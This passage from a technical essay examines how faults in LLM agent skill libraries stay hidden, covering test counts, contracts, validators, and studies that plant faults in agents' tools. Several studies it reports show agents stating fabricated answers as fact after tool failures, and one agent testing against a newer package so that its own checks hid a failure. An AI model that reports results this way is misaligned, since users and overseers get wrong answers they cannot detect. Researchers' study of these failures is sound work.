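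*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives a better view of old mistakes because it keeps testing after a failure. It had 15 models extend their own programs through 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. At each checkpoint, it ran hidden tests for the new features along with all the tests from earlier checkpoints. GPT-5.5, the best model, passed the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints but passed all the tests at only 14.8%. So at about 26 of the 55 checkpoints where it passed the new tests, an older feature was broken. Some of those older features may never have worked.

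A maintainer who looked only at tests of the newest feature would have accepted all 55. The same could happen in a skill library, where a new composite skill passes its own test while a skill it calls is wrong for other inputs. But a coding agent can edit any of its old code at each round, and the requirements change as it goes, so some failures come from a design that no longer fits. In a skill library, an old skill usually has to do the same job as before.

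SlopCodeBench also shows a drawback of avoiding small, reusable pieces. Agents tended to add new logic to already complicated functions instead of writing separate ones. In one problem, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. On average, duplicated code nearly doubled. A library owner who bans nesting may likewise get long skills that each contain their own copy of get_record.

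Prompting the agent to avoid verbose code or to plan first produced tidier first versions, but in most cases quality still declined as the work went on. The prompts also raised the cost of each checkpoint by about 12% and slightly reduced the number of checkpoints at which all tests passed.

### Choosing a depth for the invented library

Applied to the report task, the three designs differ mainly in what happens between get_record and the summary.

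| Design | Who reads the record before the summary | What happens to an empty field |
|---|---|---|
| build_report calls the other skills | no one | it becomes a gap in the report, with no warning |
| the agent runs each flat skill itself | the model | the model may notice it and query the database directly |
| the agent follows a checked plan | the model, with a stated condition to check | the check catches it if the condition mentions that field |

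The flat design is a sensible default for a library whose primitives no one has tested well. It is less convenient, because a model that reads 20 records has more text to process and could overlook a gap in one. However, all three models in SkillCraft used fewer tokens with flat skills, which suggests that nesting saves less than it seems to.

A second level makes more sense when many skills need the same steps, because a single repair then reaches all of them. Before adding it, the owner should run the lower skill on awkward inputs, such as old or incomplete records, and make sure the caller can handle one bad item without losing the rest. If compile_breed_encyclopedia had recorded which breed failed and carried on, it would have kept the other entries.

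It also matters which model writes the lower skill. In a small SkillCraft test on eight hard tasks, four models each ran flat skills written by all four. Every model succeeded on every task with Claude's skills, which cut token use by 54% to 81%. The effect of Minimax's skills ranged from an 18% cut in token use to a 48% increase. If the strongest available model can write only some of the skills, the best candidates are those that other skills call.

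## Checking a skill before others are built on it

Because get_record fails on 4% of records, it has a 96% chance of passing one test on a random record and a 0.96ⁿ chance of passing n such tests. For a 95% chance of meeting the fault at least once, that figure must fall to 5% or less:

0.96ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.96 ≈ 73.4

That means 74 tests. The number is roughly 3 divided by the share of inputs that trigger the fault, so rarer faults take more tests to find.

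| Share of inputs that trigger the fault | Tests for a 95% chance of meeting it | Chance that 15 tests all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 4% |
| 10% | 29 | 21% |
| 4% | 74 | 54% |
| 1% | 299 | 86% |

These figures apply only if the tester recognises every wrong result. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the agents' own checks caught only 61% of wrong results. At that rate, finding the 4% fault would take 122 tests. For get_record, the tester needs an independent answer to compare against, such as the same record read directly from the database.

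### Choosing inputs that differ

Running get_record 74 times on the same record amounts to a single test. Repeated runs are more useful for an instruction skill, whose results vary, but they still don't test the skill on other inputs.

The calculation also assumes that the test records are a random sample of those the skill will process later. Records from the agent's current task usually aren't. If the 4% all come from one old data source, 74 records from recent tasks might include none of them.

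Choosing test inputs deliberately can work better than sampling them at random. Suppose the database combines 25 sources of equal size and get_record fails on every record from one of them. Testing one record from each source takes 25 tests and is certain to find the fault. But the tester may vary the wrong thing, such as the customer's country when the fault depends on the record's age.

Testers can also make up inputs. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026) describes a system that runs candidate skills on synthetic data when live data is expensive or unstable, and checks that they accept every required argument and give stable outputs. Made-up records can include rare cases, such as a missing date, but only the ones the tester thinks of.

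Some tests should use tasks where the skill should not activate. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about company filings. The system tests a new skill on questions outside its scope and does not promote the skill if it activates on any of them.

### Testing before anything calls the skill

Testing get_record directly gives the tester the raw record to compare with the database. The owner could instead wait and test it through build_report. Four reports on 20 records each would cover 80 records and have a 96% chance of triggering the fault, but the tester would have to notice one missing fact somewhere in 80 summaries.

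Early repair also takes less work. Before summarise_record exists, the owner only has to correct get_record. Once the agent has written summarise_record and build_report, the owner must also retest both and redo any saved output that contains the gaps. The agent may also have written workarounds for the gaps into the newer skills, and the repair could make that code unnecessary or wrong.

### How many successes real systems require

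Some systems now require a skill to succeed more than once. *Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) modifies ASPIRE, a system in which a model writes programs for simulated robots and saves lessons for later tasks. ASPIRE stores a lesson if a fresh run of the model can reproduce the repair from its description. Skeptic also requires the program behind the lesson to succeed from at least 8 of 15 starting positions. A separate service checks this using the run records, and the agents can't edit the library.

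This rule alone raised success on 60 tasks from 70.1% to 81.3%. The gain appeared only after the system reran its weaker tasks with the complete library. On first attempts, success was lower with the rule than without it (54.0% against 61.3%). This pattern would be expected if the rule helped by producing a better library, but luck could explain part of the gain. Two runs of the unmodified system scored 63.6% and 76.6%, a 13-point difference that is larger than the 11.2-point gain.

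Eight out of 15 is also a low threshold. A program that works half the time has a 50% chance of meeting it, and one that fails on 4% of starts would almost always meet it. The rule is good at excluding programs that mostly fail, but not those with a rare fault.

According to *Learning by Doing*, Zep can admit a skill after one verified success but marks it provisional. It then calculates a trust value for the skill, the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval, which is a standard range for a success rate estimated from a limited number of trials. If all n trials succeed, the lower end is n / (n + 3.84), which gives 21% after one success, 72% after ten and 95% after 74. Successes that only the agent reports don't count as trials.

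However, each trial is a whole task, so it could count as a success despite a masked fault in get_record. Agents can also use a provisional skill immediately, although it ranks lower in search. Li warns that judging skills by later use takes few resources but may admit harmful ones before there is enough evidence. A library owner could reduce this risk by forbidding other skills from calling provisional ones, while still letting agents use them directly.

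A skill described as "validated" may still be faulty. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) found that, in a library of 163 skills for researchers, every skill gets checks on its name, description and format, but only 105 must also pass a suite of ten further checks, such as whether scripts parse. Two of the other 58 contained broken file paths. A skill with get_record's fault could pass all of these checks. Surveys can also mislead readers about how a system checks its skills. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) lists Voyager among systems that require unit tests, although Voyager stores a skill after its critic approves one run.

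### Contracts and validators

Tests cover only the inputs someone tried. A *contract* states what must be true before a skill runs (its preconditions) and what must be true of its result (its postconditions), so code can check every call. *Loop Engineering* (2026) traces its version to Design by Contract, an established method in software engineering.

Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, write a contract as (P, O, A, V, F). For get_record, it could look like this:

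| Part | Meaning | Contract for get_record |
|---|---|---|
| P | preconditions | the database contains a record with this number |
| O | operation | the code that fetches the record |
| A | artifact, meaning the output and its type | a record with a fixed list of fields |
| V | validator | no field is empty if the database holds a value for it |
| F | known failure modes | none yet |

A *validator* is a check on one skill's output that runs before another skill uses that output. Here is how it would work when build_report reaches a record with the fault:

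1. get_record returns the record with an empty field.
2. The validator finds the empty field and runs a separate database query for that value.
3. The query returns a value, so the validator raises an error that names get_record, the record and the field.
4. build_report lists the record as unavailable and continues with the other 19.

The incomplete record never reaches summarise_record, and the owner learns which skill to repair. SkillCraft's verifier would have accepted the record, because it rejects an output only when more than half of its fields are empty or zero. The fourth step requires build_report to handle the error, because otherwise the validator would turn a small gap into a crash, as happened with the dog encyclopedia.

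The separate query is important because a validator that rejected every empty field would also reject records for which the database has no value. If get_record fails because its code uses an outdated column name, a validator that uses the same name will also find nothing and approve the empty field.

This validator would still accept a wrong value in a field that isn't empty. A check can be too weak even when it runs at every step. *ContractSkill* (2026) describes website skills in which each action has its own check. After typing, the system checks that the text box contains the right value. After a click, it checks that the page has changed, but clicking the wrong link would also change the page.

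The best postcondition often comes from a failure. *Loop Engineering* describes a deployment service that accepted a request before the running software had changed. The skill's contract now requires evidence of which version is running and whether it is healthy.

*Knowledge Activation* (2026) argues that workflows built from well-validated skills inherit the checks of every skill in them, much as well-typed functions combine into a well-typed program. This is true of the properties that the validators check, but two skills can be incompatible in a way that neither contract covers. If get_price returns euros and write_table labels the column in dollars, both can pass their own checks and still produce a wrong table.

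### SkillOps

SkillOps uses these contracts to maintain a whole library. It links skills in a graph with four kinds of connection:

- *Dependency*: one skill's output can meet part of another's preconditions.
- *Compatibility*: one skill's output has the type that another needs as input.
- *Redundancy*: two skills have the same preconditions and outputs.
- *Alternative*: two skills reach the same goal in different ways.

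Dependency links follow data instead of calls. They could therefore connect build_report to write_table, which an ordinary call graph misses.

A maintenance pass can merge duplicate skills, repair or retire a skill, add a missing validator, or add an adapter that converts one skill's output into the type another needs. Most of this follows fixed rules. For example, SkillOps adds a validator by copying a checklist from a similar skill that has one. This takes little compute, but it doesn't help if no similar skill has a suitable check.

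SkillOps can also pass risk along dependency links. Each skill starts with a local risk score between 0 and 1, based on signs such as failures and missing validators. SkillOps then repeatedly updates the scores:

new risk = (1 − α) × local risk + α × highest risk among the skills that feed into it

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much risk passes from one skill to the next. Suppose α is 0.5, get_record keeps a risk of 0.8, and the other two skills have local risks of 0.2. Then summarise_record gets 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, and build_report gets 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. The calculated risk falls with each step away from get_record, but the actual risk rises, because a summary depends on one record and a report depends on 20.

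Song and colleagues tested SkillOps on 185 tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. They then removed one component at a time:

| Version, with 200 skills | Success |
|---|---|
| complete SkillOps | 79.5% |
| without passing risk along links | 79.0% |
| without any library maintenance | 71.9% |
| without repairs | 55.9% |
| without added validators | 38.0% |
| without adapters | 13.2% |

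The drop from 79.5% to 38.0% without validators looks like strong evidence for them. However, it is hard to reconcile with the drop of only 7.6 points when all maintenance is removed, because maintenance adds the validators to the library. One possible explanation is that SkillOps also inserts validators while planning a task, and the test without validators removed those too.

If the added validators helped by catching faults in the library, you would expect them to matter more in a larger one. In a separate measurement of costs, a maintenance pass added five validators to a library of 200 skills and 133 to one of 1,000. But removing validators with 1,000 skills lowered success from 80.0% to 38.8%, almost the same drop as in the smaller library.

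The grader also limits what the test can show. It requires the agent's planned actions to match a reference sequence exactly, so a different plan that would also work counts as a failure. Because it scores only the plan, the test can't show whether validators catch wrong values during a run. Removing risk scores changed the result by about one task out of 185. Song and colleagues explain that the planner doesn't yet use the validator fields when it selects skills, which makes the large drop without validators even harder to interpret.

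There are other reasons for caution:

- The library is partly synthetic. Its 229 real skills are enough for the 200-skill test, but larger libraries contain duplicates and deliberately damaged copies. The damage includes outdated references and missing checklists, but not a skill that silently returns a wrong value.
- The language model behind the competing agents was GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now several generations old.
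- SkillOps received the correct arguments for each task, such as which object to move. A simple planner that received the same arguments also scored 79.5%. Without them, SkillOps scored 77.3% and the planner 70.8%.

When Song and colleagues gave the maintained library to seven other agents, success rose by 0 to 2.9 points. SkillOps is a useful design for recording contracts, but its results don't show how much validators help.

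### Skill-V

A contract can itself be wrong. *SKILL-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats each stored skill as a versioned claim that later tasks can refute. The skills are written instructions, and each can have a rubric that states when the skill applies and what the agent should or shouldn't do. Code checks the agent's actions and observations against the rubric. It ignores the model's reasoning, so an action the agent planned but never carried out doesn't count.

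After each task, Skill-V compares the rubric's verdict with the real outcome. If the rubric passes a run that failed, it may be too loose. If it fails a run that succeeded, it may be too strict. Two revisions show how this works:

- A skill for keeping count of objects passed a run in which the agent collected one object but needed two. The revised rubric counts distinct objects.
- A skill for avoiding repeated checks failed a successful run because the agent had performed the same action twice in a row. The revised rubric objects only after three repetitions.

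A language model proposes the revisions, so they need checking too. Skill-V replays the old and new rubrics on past runs. It accepts a revision only if the new rubric does no worse than the old one in how often it disagrees with outcomes, what share of successful runs it rejects, and how accurate it is when successes and failures have equal weight. A revision that changes a mandatory criterion must also improve at least one of these measures. This prevents a rubric from getting worse on the recorded runs, but an accepted rubric can still be poor. The revised rule on repeated actions still rejected two-thirds of the successful runs in its evidence.

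Skill-V succeeded on 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks with this gate and 75.0% without it. Without the gate, it accepted 46 revisions instead of ten, and nine of the 46 made at least one measure worse. Adding skills without checking them doesn't seem to help either, since a library that only gained new skills reached 68.8%, while one that never changed reached 73.4%.

The success rates in these comparisons match whole numbers of tasks out of 64, the size of the validation batch. If each version ran on 64 tasks, the versions with and without the gate differed by 13 tasks, and the fixed and growing libraries differed by only three. The 13-task gap is probably too large to be explained by luck in the choice of tasks. However, Ma and colleagues also trained the agent's model while the library changed, and they report only one success rate per version, so differences between training runs could account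 for part of either gap.

Skill-V is better at correcting skills than at keeping bad ones out. A new skill is available to the agent immediately, before it has a rubric, and the ALFWorld library gained 150 entries this way. Skill-V also never deletes a skill, so a flawed one stays in the library with narrower limits on its use. The replay check depends on old runs, which can be misleading if the environment has changed. A library whose skills call one another would still need to test each skill before its first call.

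### What checking costs and what it saves

Testing a code skill such as get_record takes far fewer calls than rewriting the reports that a fault spoils. Suppose one in ten new primitives has a fault that affects 4% of inputs. Testing ten primitives 74 times each takes 740 calls and has a 95% chance of finding the faulty one. If nobody finds it until the agent has written 1,000 reports, each using 20 calls to get_record, about 560 reports will have gaps. Rewriting those takes 11,200 calls, or 20,000 if the owner can't tell which reports to redo.

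In this example, testing saves calls overall if the agent would write about 70 or more reports before anyone noticed the fault. For a skill that the agent will use only a few times, redoing the work can take fewer calls. These figures count only calls, not the work of preparing correct answers for the tests or any harm from decisions that people made using incomplete reports.

Instruction skills take much more compute to test because each test is a full agent run. Chen and colleagues measured 0.26 million tokens per task for GPT-5.2 with flat skills, so 74 tests would use about 19 million. An owner might settle for 14 tests, enough to find a fault that affects a fifth of inputs, and use a validator to catch rarer faults.

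Stricter checks can also reduce token use. Skeptic, including its verifier's runs, used 1.27 million tokens per 100 successful runs, compared with 1.87 million for ASPIRE. But Skeptic also gave the model better records of what went wrong in failed attempts, so the stricter admission rule may explain only part of the difference.

Validators add little work at run time if they make extra checks only when something looks wrong. The get_record validator sends a second query only when a field is empty, which the fault would cause less than once per 20-record report on average. Upkeep takes more work. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) notes that weak criteria provide little assurance, overly rigid ones can reject valid behaviour, and the contracts need maintenance. If the database gains a new field, for example, someone has to decide whether get_record must return it.

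The effort spent checking a skill should therefore depend on what will call it. In the invented library, get_record should go through the full 74 tests and a validator before the agent writes summarise_record. The write_table skill has no dependents, so testing it on a few varied tables is enough until another skill needs to call it.

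## Judging whether later tasks will expose the fault

Suppose nobody runs those 74 tests, and the agent builds summarise_record and build_report on top of the faulty get_record. Each later report is another chance to notice the fault. The more easily a fault in get_record can stay hidden, the less the owner can learn about it from a run of successful reports.

### Three conditions for a visible failure

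Software testers studied this problem long before anyone built LLM agents. Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, list three things that must happen, in this order, before a fault makes a program fail:

1. An input makes the program run the faulty code.
2. The faulty code produces a wrong value.
3. The wrong value changes the program's output.

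A task won't expose the fault in Voyager's craftWoodenPlanks if the inventory already holds a log, because the branch with the mistake never runs. get_record runs its faulty code on every call, but it returns a wrong value, an empty field, for only 4% of records. Even then, the task won't expose the fault if the caller never uses that field.

Voas (1992), in *PIE*, turned these conditions into measurements. The letters stand for propagation, infection and execution. To apply the method to one line of code, a tester does the following:

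- *Execution*: run the program on random inputs and count how often it reaches the line.
- *Infection*: alter the line slightly and count how often the altered line produces a different value. In Voas and Miller's example, this happens 345 times out of 1,000, which gives 0.345.
- *Propagation*: pause the program after the line, overwrite a variable with a random value, let the program continue, and count how often the output changes. In their example, it changes 3 times out of 10, which gives 0.3.

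If every input reached that line, a fault there would show up in roughly 0.345 × 0.3, or about 10%, of test runs.

This method assumes that the tester can recognise a wrong output. The maintainer of a skill library often can't, so the third condition has to be stricter: the wrong value must reach something that a person or a program checks. A fault can therefore stay hidden because the wrong value disappears and the result is correct, which does no harm on that run, or because the result is wrong but unchecked.

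### How often a wrong value disappears

Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, measured how often wrong values inside a program don't affect its output. In their example, one line of a function should turn 5 into 7, but a fault makes it produce 15. A later line keeps only the remainder after division by 4, which is 3 in both cases, so the function still returns the right answer. An input of 4 exposes the fault, because the function returns 0 instead of 2.

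In one study, researchers ran faulty and repaired versions of real Java code side by side and compared their internal values. In tests of individual functions, the result was wrong in 139,010 of 258,372 runs. In the other runs, the bug hadn't changed any value, so whenever it did change one, the function's result was wrong.

The result was different for whole programs. Jahangirova and colleagues ran Closure Compiler, a tool that shortens JavaScript code, on thousands of files from popular projects. The files triggered only 22 of its 132 known bugs. The output was wrong in 80.3% of the 528 runs that triggered a bug. In another 11.4% (60 runs), a wrong value appeared but never reached the output. Four bugs caused all 60 of these runs, and one of them caused 41.

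These bugs usually stayed hidden because the faulty code never ran. The study may understate masking, in which an error occurs but doesn't reach the output, because it included only bugs that somebody had already found and fixed. Earlier studies, which mostly used planted faults, found that about 10% to 78% of errors were masked.

These results support testing get_record directly, because a wrong value then has little code to pass through. They also support checking intermediate results, as a validator does, when a test covers a whole chain of skills.

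### Applying the conditions to build_report

build_report calls get_record 20 times, so the faulty code always runs. About 56% of reports include at least one record with an empty field. Whether anyone notices depends on what the code above get_record does with the gap.

Suppose that in 70% of the affected reports, summarise_record fills every gap with the word "unknown" and carries on. In the other 30%, a gap falls in a field that the code has to split into parts, such as an address, and the code crashes. The results are then:

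- 44% of all reports are complete.
- 17% crash (0.56 × 0.30).
- 39% are wrong but raise no error (0.56 × 0.70).

An owner who counts only crashes would think the skill works 83% of the time, but it works only 44% of the time. Of the 83 reports the agent delivers, 39 lack a fact that the database holds. SkillCraft's nested skills had a similar gap. Their error-free run rates were often 95% to 99%, but GPT-5.2 completed fewer tasks with them.

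The share of gaps that the code fills quietly also determines how long the fault is likely to stay hidden:

| Affected reports filled quietly | Reports that crash | Wrong reports with no error | Average number of wrong reports before the first crash | Chance of no crash in 30 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 0% | 0 | almost 0% |
| 70% | 17% | 39% | 2.3 | 0.4% |
| 95% | 3% | 53% | 19 | 43% |
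| 100% | 0% | 56% | no crash ever occurs | 100% |

If the code quietly fills 70% of affected reports, 30 reports without a crash are strong evidence that get_record doesn't have this fault. But if it fills all of them, no number of reports without a crash is evidence of that. The owner therefore needs a rough idea of this percentage before treating a lack of crashes as a good sign.

The 70% is invented, but an owner could estimate the real figure using Voas's propagation step. The owner would take 20 complete records, blank one field in one of them, run build_report, and note whether anything raises an error, then repeat this with different records and fields. If 14 of 20 trials raise no error, the estimate is 70%, although with so few trials the true figure could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Reports with two gaps have two chances to crash, so testing with one gap slightly overstates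 how often the fault stays hidden.

Planting values that are wrong but not empty is also useful. *RITE* (2026), which tests shopping agents, defines a silent error as an output that has the right format but the wrong content and raises no exception. Its categories include a similar item in place of the right one, a changed attribute, a shifted number and an out-of-date value. Such a fault in get_record would probably never crash build_report.

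### How error handling hides faults

Filling a gap with "unknown" would have saved SkillCraft's dog encyclopedia, but it puts the same word in the report whether the database has no value or get_record failed to return one.

Voas and Miller explain this effect using the ratio of possible inputs to possible outputs. A module that turns many different inputs into a few outputs discards information, which can hide a wrong value. They recommend keeping such modules few and simple, and testing them by methods other than random testing.

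They also suggest that a module return more of its internal state, and acknowledge that this conflicts with the usual advice to hide a module's inner workings. For example, summarise_record could return the summary along with a short list of the empty fields and the skill that supplied them. build_report could then print the report and log the list.

*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools that agents use, gives a related reason to keep such records. A limitation at one stage can carry over into later analysis unless the system records where each result came from. The audit also cautions that the underlying tool isn't always to blame for a silent failure, because the code connecting it to the agent may have dropped part of the result.

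Other common kinds of error handling can hide faults too. If a skill retries until a call succeeds, an intermittent fault shows up only as a delay. If it skips records that cause errors, its output is shorter but looks complete. Such error handling is fine as long as the skill logs what it did.

A crash is better than a silent wrong answer because the report doesn't reach anyone who might rely on it, and the owner finds out that something is wrong. The error message may point to the wrong skill, as it did with the dog breeds, but it gives the owner somewhere to start. Voas and Miller note that the hardest faults to repair are the ones that rarely cause failures, because each failure is a clue to where the fault is. The validator's error is better still, because build_report can handle it and keep the other 19 records.

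### Whether a caller's tests catch faults in what it calls

An owner might hope that good tests for build_report would also catch faults in get_record. In *Can we trust tests to automate dependency updates?*, Hejderup and Gousios (2022) studied whether a Java project's tests catch faults in the outside packages it uses. Developers often rely on these tests to decide whether a new version of a package is safe.

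They first measured how much of this outside code the tests ran in 521 projects chosen for signs of good testing practice. They then planted more than 1.1 million simple faults, such as a changed comparison or arithmetic operator, in the packages used by 262 projects, but only in functions that the tests ran.

| | Packages the project calls directly | Packages reached through other packages |
|---|---|---|
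| Share of calls that the tests covered | 58% | 21% |
| Share of planted faults that the tests caught | 47% | 35% |

The second row is therefore the detection rate for faults that already met the first condition. Multiplying the two rows gives an estimate for faults anywhere in the code a project uses, about 27% for direct dependencies and 7% for indirect ones. These estimates are rough because the rows come from different sets of projects.

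get_record is an indirect dependency of build_report, so the right-hand column is the closer comparison. A test for build_report also has a particular weakness that these figures don't capture. If its author wrote the expected report by running the skills and copying the result, the test treats the gaps as correct.

Planted faults may not behave like real ones. When Jahangirova and colleagues tested single functions, wrong values from planted faults disappeared in 3.7% of runs, while those from real faults never did. Real faults might therefore be somewhat easier to catch once they produce a wrong value. However, Hejderup and Gousios chose well-tested projects, and an agent that writes one quick test per skill is unlikely to do as well.

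They also built a tool that compares the old and new versions of a package, without running the code, and follows the call graph to see whether the changed functions can affect the project. It caught 74% of planted faults in direct dependencies and 64% in indirect ones, but raised more false alarms because it can't always distinguish harmless rewrites from harmful ones. For a skill library, these results support retesting every skill that depends on a changed one instead of waiting for a test to fail.

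### What happens when researchers plant errors in an agent's tools

An agent can notice problems that code can't detect, such as a price that seems far too low. Several experiments have tested this by planting faults in the tools agents use. An early one, *Tools Fail* (2024), found that models often trusted wrong outputs that came without an error message, including results from a broken calculator.

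In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In most trials, a single tool call returned either an explicit error, such as a timeout, or a believable wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. A separate model judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

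Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. But they also did so in 26.8% of trials where Kraishan had planted no fault, partly because the tasks themselves produce some errors. If agents made reports unrelated to a planted fault at the same rate in every trial, they noticed about 88% of the explicit errors and 44% of the wrong values.

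Noticing is only part of the problem, since an agent may still give a wrong answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, compared agents' final answers with the correct ones in 2,100 runs with planted faults. They used four agents, 30 tasks and nine kinds of fault. Three of the faults show the range:

| What the tool did | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Reported the problem or gave no answer |
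|---|---|---|---|
| returned part of the data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| returned garbled data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| refused permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a tool returned half of the rows in a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Refused permission led to far fewer correct answers, but also to fewer than half as many wrong ones. The 38.3% is probably too low for truly partial data, because the partial-data fault left the output unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

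Kaynar and colleagues also varied what the tool returned at the same point in a task. Agents were right 55.6% of the time when the tool returned a valid but empty result, and 42.0% when it returned misleading partial data. A record with one empty field looks more like the partial data case, since its other fields are normal.

They then added a monitor, which combines a stronger model that watches the agent's steps with code that checks the final answer against the tool outputs. The monitor reduced the share of runs with wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. One of its checks recalculates totals from the rows that the agent retrieved, so the $32,000 total would pass because it is the correct sum of those rows. This kind of check can catch a number that the agent invented, but not a fault in get_record.

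The evidence on simpler remedies is mixed. In Kraishan's experiment, an instruction to check each tool result didn't improve detection, although a short warning had helped in *Tools Fail*. Models that reason at length before acting noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than their ordinary versions. But Kaynar and colleagues found that agents gave wrong answers 8.3 percentage points more often when they couldn't write out their reasoning. The studies measured different things, so both results could be true. Neither study tested the strongest current models, which may notice more faults.

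Even a task's official check can miss a wrong value. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) planted faults from real production incidents in agents' tools. The wrong values spread to later steps in about one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two-thirds of those runs still passed. An automatic detector caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured data, but only 6 of 27 that were hidden in believable text. An empty field in get_record is therefore the easier kind of fault to detect, but it becomes the harder kind once summarise_record turns the record into prose.

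No published experiment seems to plant a faulty primitive skill beneath composite skills and count how often later tasks expose it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) lists earlier work that planted errors in tool outputs, tool descriptions and groups of cooperating agents, and its own test plants a wrong input to a tool. In the experiments by Kraishan and by Kaynar and colleagues, the model reads the faulty output itself. It doesn't read that output when build_report runs, so agents would probably notice fewer faults in that case.

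### How failures caused by skills look in practice

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, studied faults that nobody had planted. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 tasks from two benchmarks and varied which instruction skills were available. When a task failed with one skill but passed with no skill or a similar one, they suspected the first skill. Because agents vary from run to run, a single such pair could be chance, so they examined the evidence by hand and kept 125 of 315 candidate failures.

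| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent did a required part of the task incorrectly | 46 |
| The agent left out a required part | 36 |
| The agent put the result in the wrong place | 24 |
| The agent worked with different software from the benchmark's checker | 13 |
| The skill's procedure was too long to finish | 4 |
| The skill didn't suit the task | 2 |

Most of these failures would be hard to see without a separate check. In one task, the agent had to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP but did not multiply by 100, so every value in the spreadsheet was 100 times too small, and nothing crashed. In another, a skill's example showed how to set several options but not the choice of model, and the agent's program lacked that option too.

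The agent's own tests can also hide a failure. In one task involving openpyxl, a Python package for spreadsheets, the agent found the project's copy too old to run, installed a newer one and tested its work with that. The benchmark's checker used the project's copy, so the work failed the check. In a run with a different skill, the agent repaired the old copy and passed.

Dong and colleagues found these 125 cases through the benchmarks' automatic checkers, so the collection leaves out any fault the checkers missed and can't show how often skills cause silent failures. The skills were also separate sets of instructions, so the study provides no evidence on how a fault passes from one stored skill to another.

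Dong and colleagues found 182 cases in which the task passed but the skill increased both tokens and time, with at least one of the two more than doubling. In 22 of these cases, the skill led the agent to use unreliable or incompatible software, which the agent then had to install, repair or debug before it could finish. A record of passes and failures would count those runs as successes, but an owner who also logs tokens and time for each task could notice that something in the library needs attention.

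## Deciding whether the new code or an older skill caused a failure

Suppose build_report crashes on its first run because get_record returned an empty field. The agent has only just written build_report, while get_record has been in the library since an earlier task. There are several reasons why the agent would suspect build_report first:

- *It is what changed.* Earlier tasks succeeded before build_report existed.
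- *It is in view.* The agent has just written the code of build_report, but it may know the older skills only by name. Hu, Liang and Zhu (2026), in *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills*, describe an agent for desktop software that sees only the name and description of each skill until it asks for the full text.
- *The older skills have passed a check.* The library lists get_record as working.
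- *The error message points to it.* In SkillCraft's dog-breed task, the empty field came from get_breed_profile, but the error named a line in analyze_breed_complete, the skill that called it.

The latest change often causes the failure, but new code also uses old skills in new ways. For example, build_report reads 20 records instead of one.

### How suspicion should shift as rewrites fail

In a made-up example, an agent writes a new skill that calls five old ones. The new code has a 30% chance of being wrong and each old skill has a 5% chance of being faulty, all independently. Any one of these mistakes makes the task fail.

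1. The chance that all five old skills are sound is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so there is a 22.6% chance that at least one is faulty.
2. The task succeeds only if the new code is right too, which gives 0.7 × 0.774, or 54.2%. It fails the other 45.8% of the time.
3. After one failure, the chance that an old skill is faulty is 22.6 / 45.8, or 49%.

When a task fails, the chance that the new code is wrong is 30 / 45.8, or 65%, and the chance that at least one old skill is wrong is about half. These add up to more than 100% because sometimes both are wrong. The chance that any particular old skill is wrong is only 11%, so the agent is right to check the new code first. But if it never looks further, it will miss the faults in old skills.

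Now suppose the agent rewrites the new code and the task fails again. If each version is wrong independently of the others, the chance that an old skill is faulty after n failed versions is:

0.226 / (0.226 + 0.774 × 0.3ⁿ)

This rises quickly because several independent versions are unlikely to all be wrong. But if the agent has misunderstood the task, every version may contain the same mistake, in which case further failures add no information. The table shows both cases and one in between, where the agent misunderstands the task 15% of the time and its other mistakes are independent. In all three cases, any single version is wrong 30% of the time.

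| Failed versions | Independent mistakes | Some mistakes repeat | Every version repeats the same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 76% | 62% | 49% |
| 3 | 92% | 65% | 49% |
| 4 | 97% | 66% | 49% |

Real agents probably fall between the outer columns. Voyager, for example, wrote its code with GPT-4 at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt each time. The prompt changes from round to round, but it includes the previous version of the code, so a mistaken idea can easily carry over.

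Rewriting the new code again soon stops being worthwhile. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the next version works is 35% after one failure and 2% after four. If every version repeats the same mistake, the chance is zero from the start. After two or three failures, it is better to run each of the five old skills on the inputs from the failed run and compare the results with known answers. If all five are right, the problem is in the new code or in the agent's understanding of the task, and a different model might do better.

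The table assumes that a faulty skill spoils every run, but get_record spoils only reports that include an affected record. In the earlier example, where the code quietly filled 70% of the affected reports, 17% of all reports crashed. If the agent tried its rewritten build_report on 20 different records, there would be an 83% chance of no crash, whatever it had changed. If it saw no crash, the agent would conclude that the rewrite had fixed the problem. Testing every version on the same 20 records avoids this mistake.

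### What Voyager does after a failure

When a task fails, Voyager prompts GPT-4 to explain whether any steps are missing from the plan and why the code doesn't complete the task. The prompt describes the retrieved skills as "useful programs" and includes an instruction to reuse them as much as possible.

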